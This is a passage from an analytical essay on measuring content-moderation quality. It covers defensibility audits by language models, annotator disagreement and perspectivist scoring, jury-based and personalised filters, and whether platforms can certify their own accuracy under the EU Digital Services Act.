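The paper doesn't report plain agreement for the random sample, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The auditor called 7.7% of the decisions indefensible. About 6% of all decisions were indefensible but matched the moderator's, which leaves about 1.7% that were indefensible and didn't match. If a fifth of all disagreements were indefensible, as was true of the misses, the classifier and the moderators disagreed on about 8.5% of decisions and agreed on a little over 90%. The rounding of "about 6%" could shift this by a few points, but the gap between agreement and the 92.3% judged defensible would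 still be tiny compared with 46.6 points. The two totals would include different decisions, since some matched the moderator's without any support in the rules and others had support but didn't match.

The remaining finding, about disagreements, depends entirely on the auditor, which labelled 1,311 of the 6,760 disagreements in the balanced sample indefensible and 5,449 defensible. If those labels were right, about four-fifths of the classifier's apparent errors broke no rule about what to remove, and a developer who retrained the classifier to eliminate them would be wasting effort or making it worse.

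### Would approving everything score well?

Approvals are easier to justify than removals. As O'Herlihy and Català explain, a removal needs a rule that authorises it, while an approval requires only that the content breaks no rule. They don't report how a program that approved everything would score.

Suppose an ordinary classifier, run on the test set of 1,000 posts, removes 54 of the 60 clear violations, 20 of the 40 doubtful posts (10 of these removals match the vote) and 6 of the 900 permitted posts.

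| | Ordinary classifier | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement with the labels | 96.8% | 92.0% |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Defensible decisions | 98.8% | 94.0% |
| Clear violations removed | 90% | 0% |

A program that does no moderation would meet both targets. Its Defensibility Index is 94%, well above the target, and its Ambiguity Index would be at most 10%, even if the auditor counted all 60 wrong approvals along with the 40 doubtful posts.

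O'Herlihy and Català propose that a platform let a classifier act alone only in communities where it meets both targets, and send decisions in other communities to people. In their test, this rule left 78.6% of decisions to the classifier and lowered the share of indefensible ones from 5.66% to 2.72%. (The paper calls this a 64.9% reduction in risk, but those two figures give 52%.) The program that approves everything would also be allowed to act alone in any community where clear violations are rare enough.

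Reddit's classifier did remove content, so its 92.3% score didn't come from leaving every post up. But without a baseline, nobody can tell how much better it did than a program that removes nothing. That depends on how many posts in the sample had removal as their only defensible decision.

### Can the auditor be trusted?

An auditor that accepts weak justifications will produce a high Defensibility Index whatever the classifier does. Language models have shown this weakness when judging programming feedback. A 2025 paper, also called *Beyond Consensus*, found that they accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. An auditor that accepted 96% of defensible decisions and caught 25% of indefensible ones would produce an index of about 92% if the true figure were 82%. These rates may not apply to Reddit's auditor, since checking a decision against written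 rules may be easier than checking feedback on code, but they show how much a lenient auditor could inflate the index.

O'Herlihy and Català give four replies to the concern that their indices reflect the auditor's preferences rather than the rules, but one of the replies is backwards. They argue that an auditor biased towards the classifier would produce a low Defensibility Index, whereas about 80% of the misses turned out to be defensible. Such an auditor would judge the classifier's misses defensible, which would make the index high. Bias would therefore produce the kind of result they cite, though an unbiased auditor could produce it too.

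The audit may also be biased. According to an appendix, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was both the classifier and the auditor on the balanced sample. The paper warns that an auditor may tend to justify the classifier's decisions when both use the same model, and it leaves tests with a different auditor to future work.

Another reply is that people's judgements match the auditor's. In a survey, 121 respondents rated how defensible the decisions were in 30 cases, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's. Each case had well over 100 ratings, so its average is reliable, but with only 30 cases the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. A rank correlation also shows only that people and the auditor rank the cases similarly. If the auditor passed every decision that people considered borderline, the index would be too high, even though the rankings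 could be the same.

The auditor's verdicts were least stable on the decisions it marked as ambiguous. This is a sign of consistency, but both measurements come from the same model, so the same mistakes could affect both.

O'Herlihy and Català ran the auditor 1,000 times on each of 100 contested cases, half of which they had picked because earlier verdicts had varied. In 44 cases, it called the same decision indefensible in between 10% and 90% of runs. The overall share of defensible verdicts stayed between 71% and 73% as they varied the randomness of the model's output. So the index may be steady for a large collection while the verdict on one user's post is close to chance. The method was weakest against adversarial justifications that cited a real rule but stretched its meaning.

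### The same decisions under fuller rules

The most convincing reply is an experiment with r/AskReddit, a large community whose moderators have refined its rules for more than a decade. The auditor assessed the same 37,286 decisions three times. The first time it had only the rule headings, such as "No questions seeking professional advice". The second time it also had the short descriptions from the community's sidebar, and the third time it had the full text from the wiki, with exceptions and worked examples.

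| Rule text | Defensibility Index | Ambiguity Index | Indefensible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | 97.4% | 18.2% | 962 |
| Headings and descriptions | 98.0% | 8.8% | 757 |
| Full text | 98.1% | 7.4% | 722 |

Only the rule text changed, so an auditor that ignored the rules would have given much the same answers each time. The short descriptions accounted for most of the drop in ambiguity, and the long list of exceptions added little. For removals, the Ambiguity Index fell from 32.0% to 10.2%, and the share that were robustly defensible rose from 48.5% to 74.6%. This is expected if removals need a rule to authorise them, since it is often unclear whether a bare heading authorises a particular removal.

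The experiment also suggests that a platform can reduce ambiguity by adding a sentence of description under each heading. If this settles half of the doubtful cases, it is a much easier fix than retraining a classifier.

This result doesn't show whether the auditor is too lenient. An auditor that passes nearly every decision could still find longer rules clearer. The Defensibility Index stayed between 97% and 98% under all three versions of the rules, which could mean that the decisions were good or that the auditor rarely rejects one. r/AskReddit's rules are also unusually thorough, so communities whose rules are only headings may have far more cases that their written rules can't settle.

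### Rules that moderators never wrote down

In some of the 5,449 disagreements that the auditor called defensible, the rules supported both decisions. In others, the classifier followed the written rules while the moderator enforced an unwritten standard, a pattern O'Herlihy and Català call "Implicit Norm Enforcement". They don't say how many cases belong to each kind.

A hypothetical gardening community has the rule "Keep it friendly", and its moderators have removed every post about party politics for years. Regular members know this and don't post about politics. A classifier approves a political post, and a moderator removes it. An auditor finds nothing about politics in the rules and marks the classifier's decision as correct. The members would probably say the classifier was wrong.

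There is some evidence that local norms of this kind matter. Alipour and colleagues estimated how much the community affects whether a language model matches a moderator's action on disputed comments. With other factors at their average or baseline values, a typical difference between communities shifted the probability of a match between 46% and 60%, even though the model had each community's rules. They conclude that local norms contribute as much to the unpredictability of disputed cases as the difficulty of the cases does.

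O'Herlihy and Català answer part of this objection. Their auditor sees past decisions, so established practice can count in favour of a decision. They also defend vague rules as a deliberate choice, because very specific rules create loopholes and broad principles let moderators handle unforeseen situations. On their account, the Ambiguity Index measures how much room the rules leave for judgement, and a high value isn't necessarily a fault.

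That works for a norm that interprets a written rule. If the moderators had always treated political arguments as unfriendly, their past decisions would be a good reason to read "Keep it friendly" that way. It works less well for a norm unconnected to any rule, because the auditor is instructed to reject reasoning that relies on ideas the rules don't contain. That instruction could also lead it to reject a sound appeal to a rule's purpose. For example, it might reject a moderator's reasoning for leaving up the charity's post because the policy never mentions quotation.

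On the policy-judgement view, an unwritten ban doesn't make removal correct. But an evaluator shouldn't conclude that the moderators are at fault, or that the classifier is ready to replace them. If moderators keep removing posts that the auditor says are permitted, someone should ask them why, and the community can then write the norm down or stop enforcing it. Until it does, those cases belong in a separate category.

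### Equally accurate classifiers that disagree

Set-valued scoring treats each post separately, so it can miss a classifier that handles similar posts differently. If a classifier removes "Ruritanians can't drive" and approves the same joke about another nationality, each decision may be defensible, but making both is hard to justify.

Differences like this can arise by chance during training. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data. They changed only the random seed, a number that sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published model and compared their labels on four sets of statements.

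For 34.2% of the statements, at least two of the 35 versions gave conflicting labels. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8.3%. For a second type of classifier, with 16 versions, the figures were 23.9% and 6.9%.

Gomez and colleagues exaggerate when they compare this to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases. The 34.2% counts a statement if even one of the 35 versions disagrees with the rest, and it can only grow as researchers train more versions. The pairwise figure doesn't have this problem. Together the two figures imply that, on a typical statement with any conflict, about 5 of the 35 versions disagreed with the other 30. The statements were also deliberately difficult. The published model classified 83% of them correctly in one dataset and only 58% to 68% in the other three, so the conflict rate on ordinary posts is probably much lower.

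Still, a user whose post stays up or comes down because of a random seed has a fair complaint, and an accuracy figure does not reveal the problem. The versions disagreed more often about statements that had divided human annotators, where both labels may sometimes have been defensible. But they also disagreed about statements on which annotators had been unanimous. If that unanimity reflected a clear answer, some versions were wrong, so disagreement between classifiers is poor evidence that a policy allows both decisions. The rate of conflict also varied with the target of the statement. For the first classifier, it was about 35% for anti-LGBTQ speech and 30% for speech against women or men.

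Later studies found similar problems in language models. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) warns that changing the layout of a written policy, but not its content, can change decisions on particular posts while the overall scores look the same. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences through seven moderation systems. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. However, the systems don't share a scale, and the researchers deliberately gave them no definition of hate speech, so some of the differences may come from different implicit policies.

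Sharing a policy seems to make models more consistent with each other. When Majumdar and colleagues gave leading models, including Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, the same typical examples of Bluesky's past decisions, the models mostly chose the same labels. But models that agree with each other can still treat targeted groups differently. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested models on identical sentences in which only the targeted group changed. Two models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One often explained its misses by calling misogynistic slurs "personal dislike". No reading of a policy that protects all these groups equally would support that difference.

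### Which figures to report

An evaluation is easiest to interpret if it separates posts with one defensible decision from posts with two. Precision, recall and F1 work as usual on the first group. The ordinary classifier in the example flagged 60 of the 960 clear posts and was right about 54. Its precision, recall and F1 on the clear posts are all 0.90, compared with an F1 of 0.80 on the whole set. The program that approves everything has a recall of zero on the clear posts. The evaluation should also report how many posts are doubtful and who decided that they were.

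Several other figures belong beside these:

- The share of defensible decisions, separately for removals and approvals, with the score of a program that approves everything as a baseline.
- Plain agreement with moderators, which readers can compare directly with the share of defensible decisions.
- How often decisions change when developers retrain the classifier with a new seed, rearrange the policy's layout or swap one protected group for another.
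- The auditor's error rates, if a model judged which decisions were defensible.

To estimate those error rates, people who know the policy should assess a random sample of audited decisions without seeing the auditor's verdicts. The sample needs plenty of decisions that the auditor passed, since a lenient auditor's mistakes would be among them. Thirty of these are too few, because if people rejected 3 of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. If they rejected 20 of 200, the range would be about 6% to 15%.

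## Should evaluation keep annotators' disagreement instead of settling it?

Set-valued scoring accepts two decisions on a post only where the policy supports both, regardless of how many people prefer each. Perspectivism, by contrast, is the view that researchers should keep differing annotations of subjective content as data instead of merging them into one answer. If six of ten annotators call the Ruritanian post toxic, a perspectivist keeps all ten labels and may test a classifier on how well it predicts the six-to-four split.

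### The case against a single label

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) calls the idea of a single truth a fallacy and proposes "crowd truth" instead, based on the intuition that many people's answers about the same sentence show the range of reasonable interpretations. It also claims that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus. Researchers can use the method without accepting such a strong claim. They can collect many answers about the Ruritanian post and still accept that either a charity or a stranger wrote it, regardless of what anyone thinks.

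Later work focused on the information lost when annotators' labels are merged. According to *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), majority voting creates artificial data that hides the ambiguity of the original data. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021), Cabitza, Campagner and Basile named the movement to preserve annotators' disagreement.

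Merging labels can also erase a minority's view completely. Suppose one annotator in ten is Ruritanian, and every Ruritanian finds a certain insult toxic but nobody else does. A majority vote labels the insult "not toxic" every time. A classifier that learns this label gets a perfect score, so the developers cannot tell from the score that a whole group disagrees.

Developers may not recognise minority opinions even when they look at the individual answers. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites research in which practitioners couldn't tell such opinions from noise. It attributes part of the confusion to the word "bias", which can mean either a statistical distance from the true value or a prejudice. If developers treat the average answer as the true value, anyone with an unusual opinion is biased in the statistical sense, and developers can then easily dismiss that person as prejudiced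 or careless.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) makes the most sweeping case for keeping annotators' disagreement. It reviews 346 papers on data annotation, selected from nearly 31,000 published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. It concludes that majority voting usually favours the views of the largest group of annotators, and that measures such as kappa reward developers for suppressing disagreement.

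They also argue that some of the agreement isn't real. On crowd-work platforms, a client can reject an answer and refuse to pay for it, and workers whose answers are rejected can lose future jobs. Workers therefore learn to guess what the client wants. If four of ten annotators find a post toxic but three of them expect the client to disagree, only one may label it toxic.

This is a good reason to distrust high agreement, but it is also a problem for perspectivists, because keeping all ten labels wouldn't recover the three opinions that annotators never gave. Munir and colleagues therefore want to change working conditions as well as how labels are combined, for example by paying annotators for their time instead of per item. Their review sorts papers into themes and doesn't estimate how much agreement comes from fear.

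The argument about pay applies differently to annotators applying a written policy, because departing from the instructions is then a mistake that the client may fairly correct. But an annotator who is afraid of having work rejected will probably guess what an unclear rule means, when reporting the problem would be more useful.

Munir and colleagues also mention that volunteers with direct experience of a subject were 1.9 times as accurate as paid crowd workers on specialised tasks. Measuring accuracy assumes that there is a right answer, so this finding supports choosing better annotators more than it supports keeping every annotator's answer.

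### Scoring a predicted split

A classifier that predicts a split needs a different kind of score. One simple formula is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and the actual share for each label:

distance = |predicted share "toxic" − actual share "toxic"| + |predicted share "not toxic" − actual share "not toxic"|

For a post that 6 of 10 people call toxic, the actual shares are 0.6 and 0.4. A lower distance is better.

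| Predicted share "toxic" | Distance |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.4 |
| 100% (a plain "toxic") | 0.8 |
| 0% (a plain "not toxic") | 1.2 |

Both plain answers lose marks, and the only perfect prediction is one that doesn't choose between them.

In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) used this formula for the third edition of Learning With Disagreements, a competition in which teams test their systems on the same data. The 2023 edition included hate speech and misogyny, but the 2025 edition covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another, so its results are only indirectly relevant to moderation.

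On irony, the best system had an average distance of 0.42. With two labels, the distance is twice the error in the predicted share of annotators choosing each label, so this system was off by an average of about 21 percentage points. A program that predicted the most common split in the training data for every item was off by 26.

Chance explains some of the remaining error, because only about five people rated each item. If exactly 60% of the population would call a reply ironic, a system that predicted 60% would still miss the split among five randomly chosen people by about 17 points on average. Small groups of annotators are therefore a weak standard for judging fine differences between systems.

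Teams could also try to predict each annotator's individual answer. On irony, the winner was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label, and no other team did significantly better than that guess. The winning system used examples of each annotator's earlier answers, and adding facts such as age and gender made almost no difference. This fits the earlier evidence that most disagreement is between people in the same groups, although another team found nationality and ethnicity useful. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't measure how well a system can predict the answers of someone new.

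EXIST, a series of competitions on detecting sexism, uses the same approach. Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of EXIST 2025*, describe an edition that covered tweets, memes and TikTok videos. In 2026 the competition used memes in English and Spanish, and ranked systems separately on predicting the split and on choosing a single label. Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, did much better at the first than at the second:

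| Question about the meme | Rank for predicting the split | Rank for single labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is it sexist? | 4 | 14 |
| Does it promote sexism or condemn it? | 4 | 12 |
| What kind of sexism is it? | 1 | 8 |

The team had designed its system to predict how annotators would split. To get single labels, it applied a 50% cut-off without testing others, so tuning the cut-off might have narrowed the gap. Fasulo and colleagues call predicting splits and predicting single labels "related but distinct objectives".

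According to UNED's *Why EXIST?*, the organisers supplemented people's stated opinions with recordings of brain activity, heart rate and eye movements from people who looked at the memes, hoping to capture how people perceive sexism unconsciously. Fasulo and colleagues found no significant difference in the brain recordings between memes that most annotators called sexist and the rest. They looked only for simple linear patterns, so a subtler signal could exist. But even a clear signal would only show how people react, and someone would still have to decide which reactions make a meme sexist.

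### Opinions and slips

Some of the four people who didn't call the post toxic may have clicked the wrong button. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to separate such slips from stable opinions. It defines a person's "primary label" as the one they would give most often if they labelled the same item many times, paying attention each time and not remembering their earlier answers.

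The method uses items that annotators happened to label twice. Suppose that an annotator departs from their primary label with probability *p*. Two answers about the same item will differ if exactly one of them is a slip, which happens with probability

*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

Jigsaw released a dataset of 1.8 million comments that included about 100,000 repeated labels. On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. Solving the equation gives a *p* of about 0.18.

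The next step is to correct the split. If a true share *s* of annotators have "toxic" as their primary label, the observed share is *s*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *s*)*p*, because some of them slip away from "toxic" and some of the others slip towards it. For the post that 6 of 10 people call toxic,

*s* = (0.60 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.18) ≈ 0.65

The estimated split among stable opinions is about 65 to 35. Gordon and colleagues present the same result as 54% toxic, 28% not toxic and 18% noise. Removing the noise makes the split less even, but most of the disagreement remains.

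They then scored an imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority label. One measure was ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Labels used for scoring | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Each person's estimated stable opinion | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
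| Every label as given | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

The recall of 0.49 means that about half of all stable "toxic" opinions were about comments that most people did not consider toxic.

The paper's summary says that performance on the toxicity task falls from 0.95 to 0.73, but the first figure is the best published model's score and the second is the hypothetical classifier's. However, the score of a real model that the team tested fell by a similar amount, from 0.97 to 0.73. For comparison, the hypothetical classifier still reached 99.7% accuracy at identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses.

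The corrected figures are rough. Another way of estimating slips, which doesn't need repeated labels, gave the imaginary classifier a ROC AUC of 0.81. The team also checked the method on items that some people had labelled at least three times, which showed their usual answers. On these items, the correction removed 27% of the error in accuracy and 36% of the error in ROC AUC.

A lower score of this kind doesn't prove that a classifier is misapplying a policy. Gordon and colleagues measured what proportion of people would agree with a classifier's decisions, rather than how many labels it matches. A platform may want to know this because it helps predict how many users a decision will annoy. But an annotator who never notices that the charity is quoting an insult will give the same wrong answer every time, and the method will count that answer as a primary label.

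### Choosing the jury

The estimated split shows how many people hold each view but not who they are. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that lets the operator choose whose views count. They trained it on Kumar's survey, which recorded the annotators' race, gender and politics.

The operator specifies the make-up of a jury, usually of 12 people, such as how many should be women or conservatives. The system picks matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how toxic each would find a new comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with 100 different juries of the same make-up and takes the median. The comment counts as toxic if the median is at least 1, which means "slightly toxic" on a scale from 0 to 4.

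A small change in the jury can reverse the outcome. Suppose the system predicts an average rating of 1.8 from Ruritanian jurors and 0.7 from everyone else. With two Ruritanians among the 12 jurors, the post gets (2 × 1.8 + 10 × 0.7) ÷ 12 = 0.88 and stays up, but with four it gets 1.07 and counts as toxic. The system can search for the smallest change that reverses the outcome, so an operator can see how far a decision depends on who is on the jury. The operator can also vary the jury by subject, for example by seating more women when a post is about women.

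The jury model, which predicts each annotator's rating, was more accurate than an ordinary classifier, which predicts an average person's. The classifier's predictions differed from individual ratings by 0.90 points on average, and by 1.12 points for Black annotators. The jury model reduced these errors to 0.61 and 0.65 points. These results support the perspectivists' complaint that a single label fits some people worse than others.

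The team then asked moderators, mostly from Discord, to design juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 usable juries, the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times as large as in the original dataset. On average, the juries' decisions differed from the ordinary classifier's 13.6% of the time, mainly on comments that annotators had disagreed about.

Munir and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that changing the jury changes 14% of outcomes, but the comparison doesn't isolate the jury's effect. The ordinary classifier was a different kind of model, and Gordon and colleagues had already found that the jury model predicted average ratings better even for the dataset's own annotators. Some decisions might therefore have changed with any jury. Using the same model to compare the moderators' juries with a jury that matched the dataset would show how much of the change was due to the choice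 of jurors.

### Someone still has to decide

A platform that knows how annotators split on a post still has to decide whether to remove it. A post that six out of ten annotators call toxic comes down if the rule requires more than half, but stays up if the rule requires two-thirds. The split doesn't determine which rule the platform should use.

Whether to remove the post depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the 60% of people who call the post toxic want it removed and the other 40% want it kept. The percentages come from the survey, but the platform has to decide how to weigh the two mistakes. If it considers an unwanted removal twice as bad as an unwanted post, the weighted harm is 2 × 40 = 80 for removing the post and 60 for keeping it, so the post should stay up.

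Choosing a jury is the same sort of decision. Someone who gives Ruritanians four seats instead of two decides how much their reactions should count, and so changes what the platform prohibits. Gordon and colleagues argue for juries because developers who take a majority vote also choose whose views count, but do so without noticing. If a platform publishes the makeup of its jury, people can at least see that choice and object to it.

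Still, a jury's make-up is a poor substitute for a rule about content. Someone who reads the generalisations policy can guess that the Ruritanian post will be removed, but they could know that the jury has six men, six women and four Ruritanians and still not know what to avoid. The jury also gives no reason for its verdict. If the author appeals, the platform can report how the jurors would probably have voted, but it can't explain which part of the post was the problem.

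The comparison with a court is misleading here, too. Real jurors discuss the evidence and apply the law as a judge explains it, whereas the people in Kumar's survey answered alone and without a definition of "toxic". Gordon and colleagues say they didn't try to reproduce jurors' discussion. They also warn that an operator who selects racist jurors will get a racist model, and that a platform could use its juries to avoid taking a position or accepting blame.

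### Could platforms avoid a single decision?

One way round the objection is to let each user decide. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system that learns what each person wants to hide. Each user's profile has a threshold between 0 and 1 for each of ten kinds of harm, such as insults, violence and dehumanisation. Most of these match the questions in Kennedy's hate-speech survey. A new user starts with the population's median thresholds.

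Language models in the roles of sociologist, linguist and psychologist assess each post. If they disagree, another model imitates the user. The user's thresholds change as they flag posts. For example, a user who has rated 50 posts and has an insult threshold of 0.60 flags the Ruritanian post, which the models scored at 0.40 for insult. The threshold then moves a fifth of the way towards the post's score, to 0.56. Once the user has rated 100 posts, the threshold moves only a tenth of the way each time.

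In their most favourable comparison, Gajewska and colleagues report accuracy 32% higher than that of systems without personal profiles. Some improvement is to be expected if people really do differ. The filter may become stricter more easily than it relaxes. It raises a threshold when the user sees a more severe post and doesn't flag it, but this can happen less often once the filter hides such posts.

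Personal filters work well for posts that mainly harm the reader who dislikes them. They do less to prevent harm that comes through other readers. A Ruritanian who hides the post won't see it, but her neighbours and employer still might see it and believe it. If somebody publishes her home address, her filter doesn't protect her. Gajewska and colleagues accept that personal thresholds must work alongside platform-wide standards, so someone must still write those standards and decide which posts break them.

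Platforms can also use milder measures than removal. For example, a platform might label posts that more than 40% of people call toxic, show them to fewer people above 60%, and remove them above 80%. It would then have to defend three cut-offs instead of one, but each would matter less. If a survey overstates the share by two points, a post just below the first cut-off wrongly gets a label, whereas under a single rule the platform might have removed it.

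Disagreement can also help a platform improve its policy. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon and colleagues suggest measuring disagreement on a small trial set of perhaps 1,000 items before collecting a full dataset. The team can then revise the task until they can't reasonably reduce the disagreement further. For example, if only Ruritanian annotators flag a phrase, it may be a slur that the policy's writers have never heard. Munir and colleagues want annotators to help write the guidelines and keep a log of the judgement calls they make.

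This last use avoids the objection because nobody has to turn the annotators' disagreement into a decision about a post. The people who write the rule take the disagreement into account, and the rule then determines the label.

### Where the two views agree and conflict

A platform can keep every annotator's answer and still treat one label as correct. It can also ask people for their opinions when deciding what to prohibit, even if it later asks annotators to set theirs aside.

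A policy can make readers' reactions part of the rule, for example by prohibiting posts that most Ruritanians would find threatening. The spread of opinion among Ruritanians then matters because it determines whether a post breaks the rule.

The views conflict over how to score a classifier that enforces an ordinary rule. Suppose seven of ten annotators mark the charity's post as a violation because they miss that it is quoting the insult. On the policy-judgement view, only "does not violate" is correct. But a classifier that confidently gives this answer has a distance of 1.4 from the annotators' split, while one that confidently repeats the majority's mistake has a distance of only 0.6, so keeping the disagreement makes the better classifier look worse.

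Perspectivists could reply that the seven made a factual mistake, and that only reasonable interpretations should be preserved. Aroyo and Welty's description of crowd truth refers to reasonable interpretations too. But this reply requires a standard of reasonableness that doesn't come from counting answers. Gordon's correction for slips can't provide one, because the seven might all repeat their mistake. For a platform's rules, the obvious standard is whether the policy supports the interpretation, and a perspectivist who adopts that standard has accepted most of the policy-judgement view.

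Counting annotators' answers can also be worse for minorities than judging which answer is right. If only one annotator in ten recognises the "lynching tree" reference, a test based on the split gives that reading a weight of 10%. An expert who reads the annotator's explanation can see that the reading is right and change the label to match.

The conflict is hardest to resolve when people agree on what a post means but differ in their values. If four of ten annotators think insults to a nationality should stay up, a perspectivist will say a label of "violates" hides a legitimate opinion. On the policy-judgement view, their opinion is about what the rule should be, so it doesn't make the label wrong, and a classifier shouldn't be penalised for contradicting that opinion.

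## Can a platform be wrong about content when it writes the rules?

An annotator who thinks insults to a nationality should stay up can still label the Ruritanian post "violates" under the generalisations policy. But the annotator may be right that the policy is bad. Critics can object that if a label is correct only relative to a policy the platform writes, the platform sets the standard for judging its own decisions. It can then raise its accuracy by rewriting the policy, without changing any decisions.

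Suppose the platform's classifier catches direct insults but misses most demeaning jokes. Training it to catch jokes might take months, but the platform could add "Jokes are allowed" to the policy in a minute, and the jokes the classifier leaves up would no longer count as misses. In the extreme case, the policy could read "A post violates this policy if our classifier flags it." The classifier would then have perfect precision and recall whatever it flagged, just as the scorer in Hart's imaginary game can't be wrong.

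Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025. In August, its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) said that its enforcement mistakes in the US had fallen by more than 75%. Meta had also switched off some automated systems, so the new rules probably don't explain the whole fall. But outsiders can't tell how much of it came from better decisions and how much from rules that fewer posts could break.

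### Application errors and rule errors

The objection treats two kinds of mistake as one. An application error is a decision that misapplies the policy in force. A rule error is a fault in the policy itself, which moderators reproduce when they apply it correctly. If a moderator removes the charity's post because she doesn't notice that it quotes the insult to condemn it, she has made an application error. If the policy said "Do not post demeaning generalisations, even to criticise them", the removal would apply the policy correctly, and any mistake would be a rule error.

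The two errors can also cancel out. Under that stricter policy, a moderator who overlooked the last four words and left the charity's post up would have misapplied the policy, but with a good result. Retraining her to apply the policy more accurately would make the platform worse.

An accuracy score counts only errors in applying the rules. A score of 95% measures how well a platform's moderators and software follow its rules, not whether the rules are good. If a platform fails to remove jokes that its rules ban, adding "Jokes are allowed" later doesn't excuse those errors, because dated records can show that the earlier version applied. Nor can a classifier score determine whether the platform should allow the jokes. A policy that banned whatever the classifier flags would score perfectly and still be a terrible rule, because users couldn't find out what to avoid and nobody could give a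 reason for any decision.

This reply only works if someone other than the platform can judge the rules. Otherwise the platform would be approving its own policies, as it used to approve its own labels.

### Standards that platforms don't write

A platform does not decide what is illegal. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on the duties of online services, defines illegal content by reference to EU law and the laws of the member states. If the threats-only platform leaves up a post that a country's criminal law prohibits, the label "does not violate" is correct under the platform's policy, but the post is still illegal, and the platform cannot change that by editing its policy.

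Platforms rarely report whether the content they moderate is illegal. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined what the eight largest social media platforms in the EU disclosed for the second half of 2025. Most reported no removals for illegality when they acted on their own initiative. LinkedIn and Pinterest stated that they file content that breaks both the law and their rules under their rules. X wrote that it takes no such measures "on the basis of illegality". Only Snapchat systematically marked which of its rule-based actions also involved illegal content, and 28.9% did.

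A platform's rules can be judged against human rights law. *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, by Wei, Zufall and Jia, points to three rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights: freedom of expression, freedom from discrimination and the freedom to conduct a business. The Charter directly binds EU institutions, not companies, but it guides how courts interpret the laws that companies must follow. It also requires any interference with a right to be proportionate, which means going no further than its purpose justifies. For example, banning every mention of Ruritania to stop insults to Ruritanians would be disproportionate because it would also stop them from discussing their own elections.

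Critics can also test a policy for consistency without taking a position on hate speech. Meta's present policy prohibits "Ruritanians are thieves" but apparently allows "Immigrants are thieves." There may be a good reason for the difference, for instance that immigration is a subject of political debate. But Meta has to give a reason, and others can then ask whether it would justify Meta's other rules.

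A platform's reason for a rule is sometimes false, which gives critics a way to challenge the rule. If a platform bans jokes about nationalities because it thinks they drive people away, a study could show that they don't. The Digital Services Act makes platforms give users a statement of reasons whenever they restrict content, and the eight platforms sent 630 million of these statements to a public database in six months. These explain decisions but seldom give the reason for the rule. Earlier studies that Trujillo and colleagues review found that most statements cite a breach of the platform's terms without naming the provision.

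The Oversight Board can recommend changes to Meta's rules as well as overturn its decisions. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations. For 80% of them, it committed either to implementing the recommendation or to "exploring the feasibility" of doing so, which commits it to very little.

### Are those standards any less disputed?

Critics reply that the platform has only moved the dispute from posts to rules. Countries disagree about which insults to prohibit, and judges within one country disagree about what the law means. Freedom of expression and freedom from discrimination support opposite decisions about the Ruritanian post, and there is no formula for weighing one against the other. Even consistency depends on a disputed judgement about which cases are alike.

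Courts and critics are outside a platform's control even when they disagree with each other, which answers the objection that the platform controls the standard. A company that loses a case over illegal content can't overturn the ruling by editing its terms of service.

The rejoinder does show that nobody can calculate an error rate for rules. An auditor can find that 12% of removals misapplied a policy, but the claim that 12% of the policy is wrong makes no sense. The law also gives platforms wide discretion over legal insults. One platform could ban the Ruritanian post and another permit it, and both rules could be lawful, consistent and backed by public reasons. The outside standards can expose a bad rule, but a rule that meets them isn't necessarily good. The self-certification objection therefore works against a company that offers its accuracy figure as evidence of good moderation,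 but not against the view that a label is a judgement under a policy, because that view doesn't imply that the policy is right.

### "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act

Even errors in applying the rules are hard to check if the platform supplies the labels. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but it doesn't specify the ground truth for measuring them. Wei and colleagues warn that a platform could choose the test data and measure that make it look best.

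A test of a deliberately crude filter shows how accuracy can mislead. The filter removed any comment containing one of ten keywords, and it was run on 1.7 million comments from news sites. Annotators had called 5.9% of them toxic. The filter found only a third of the toxic comments, and 42% of what it removed was harmless. Its accuracy was still nearly 95%, but a program that removed nothing would have scored 94.1%.

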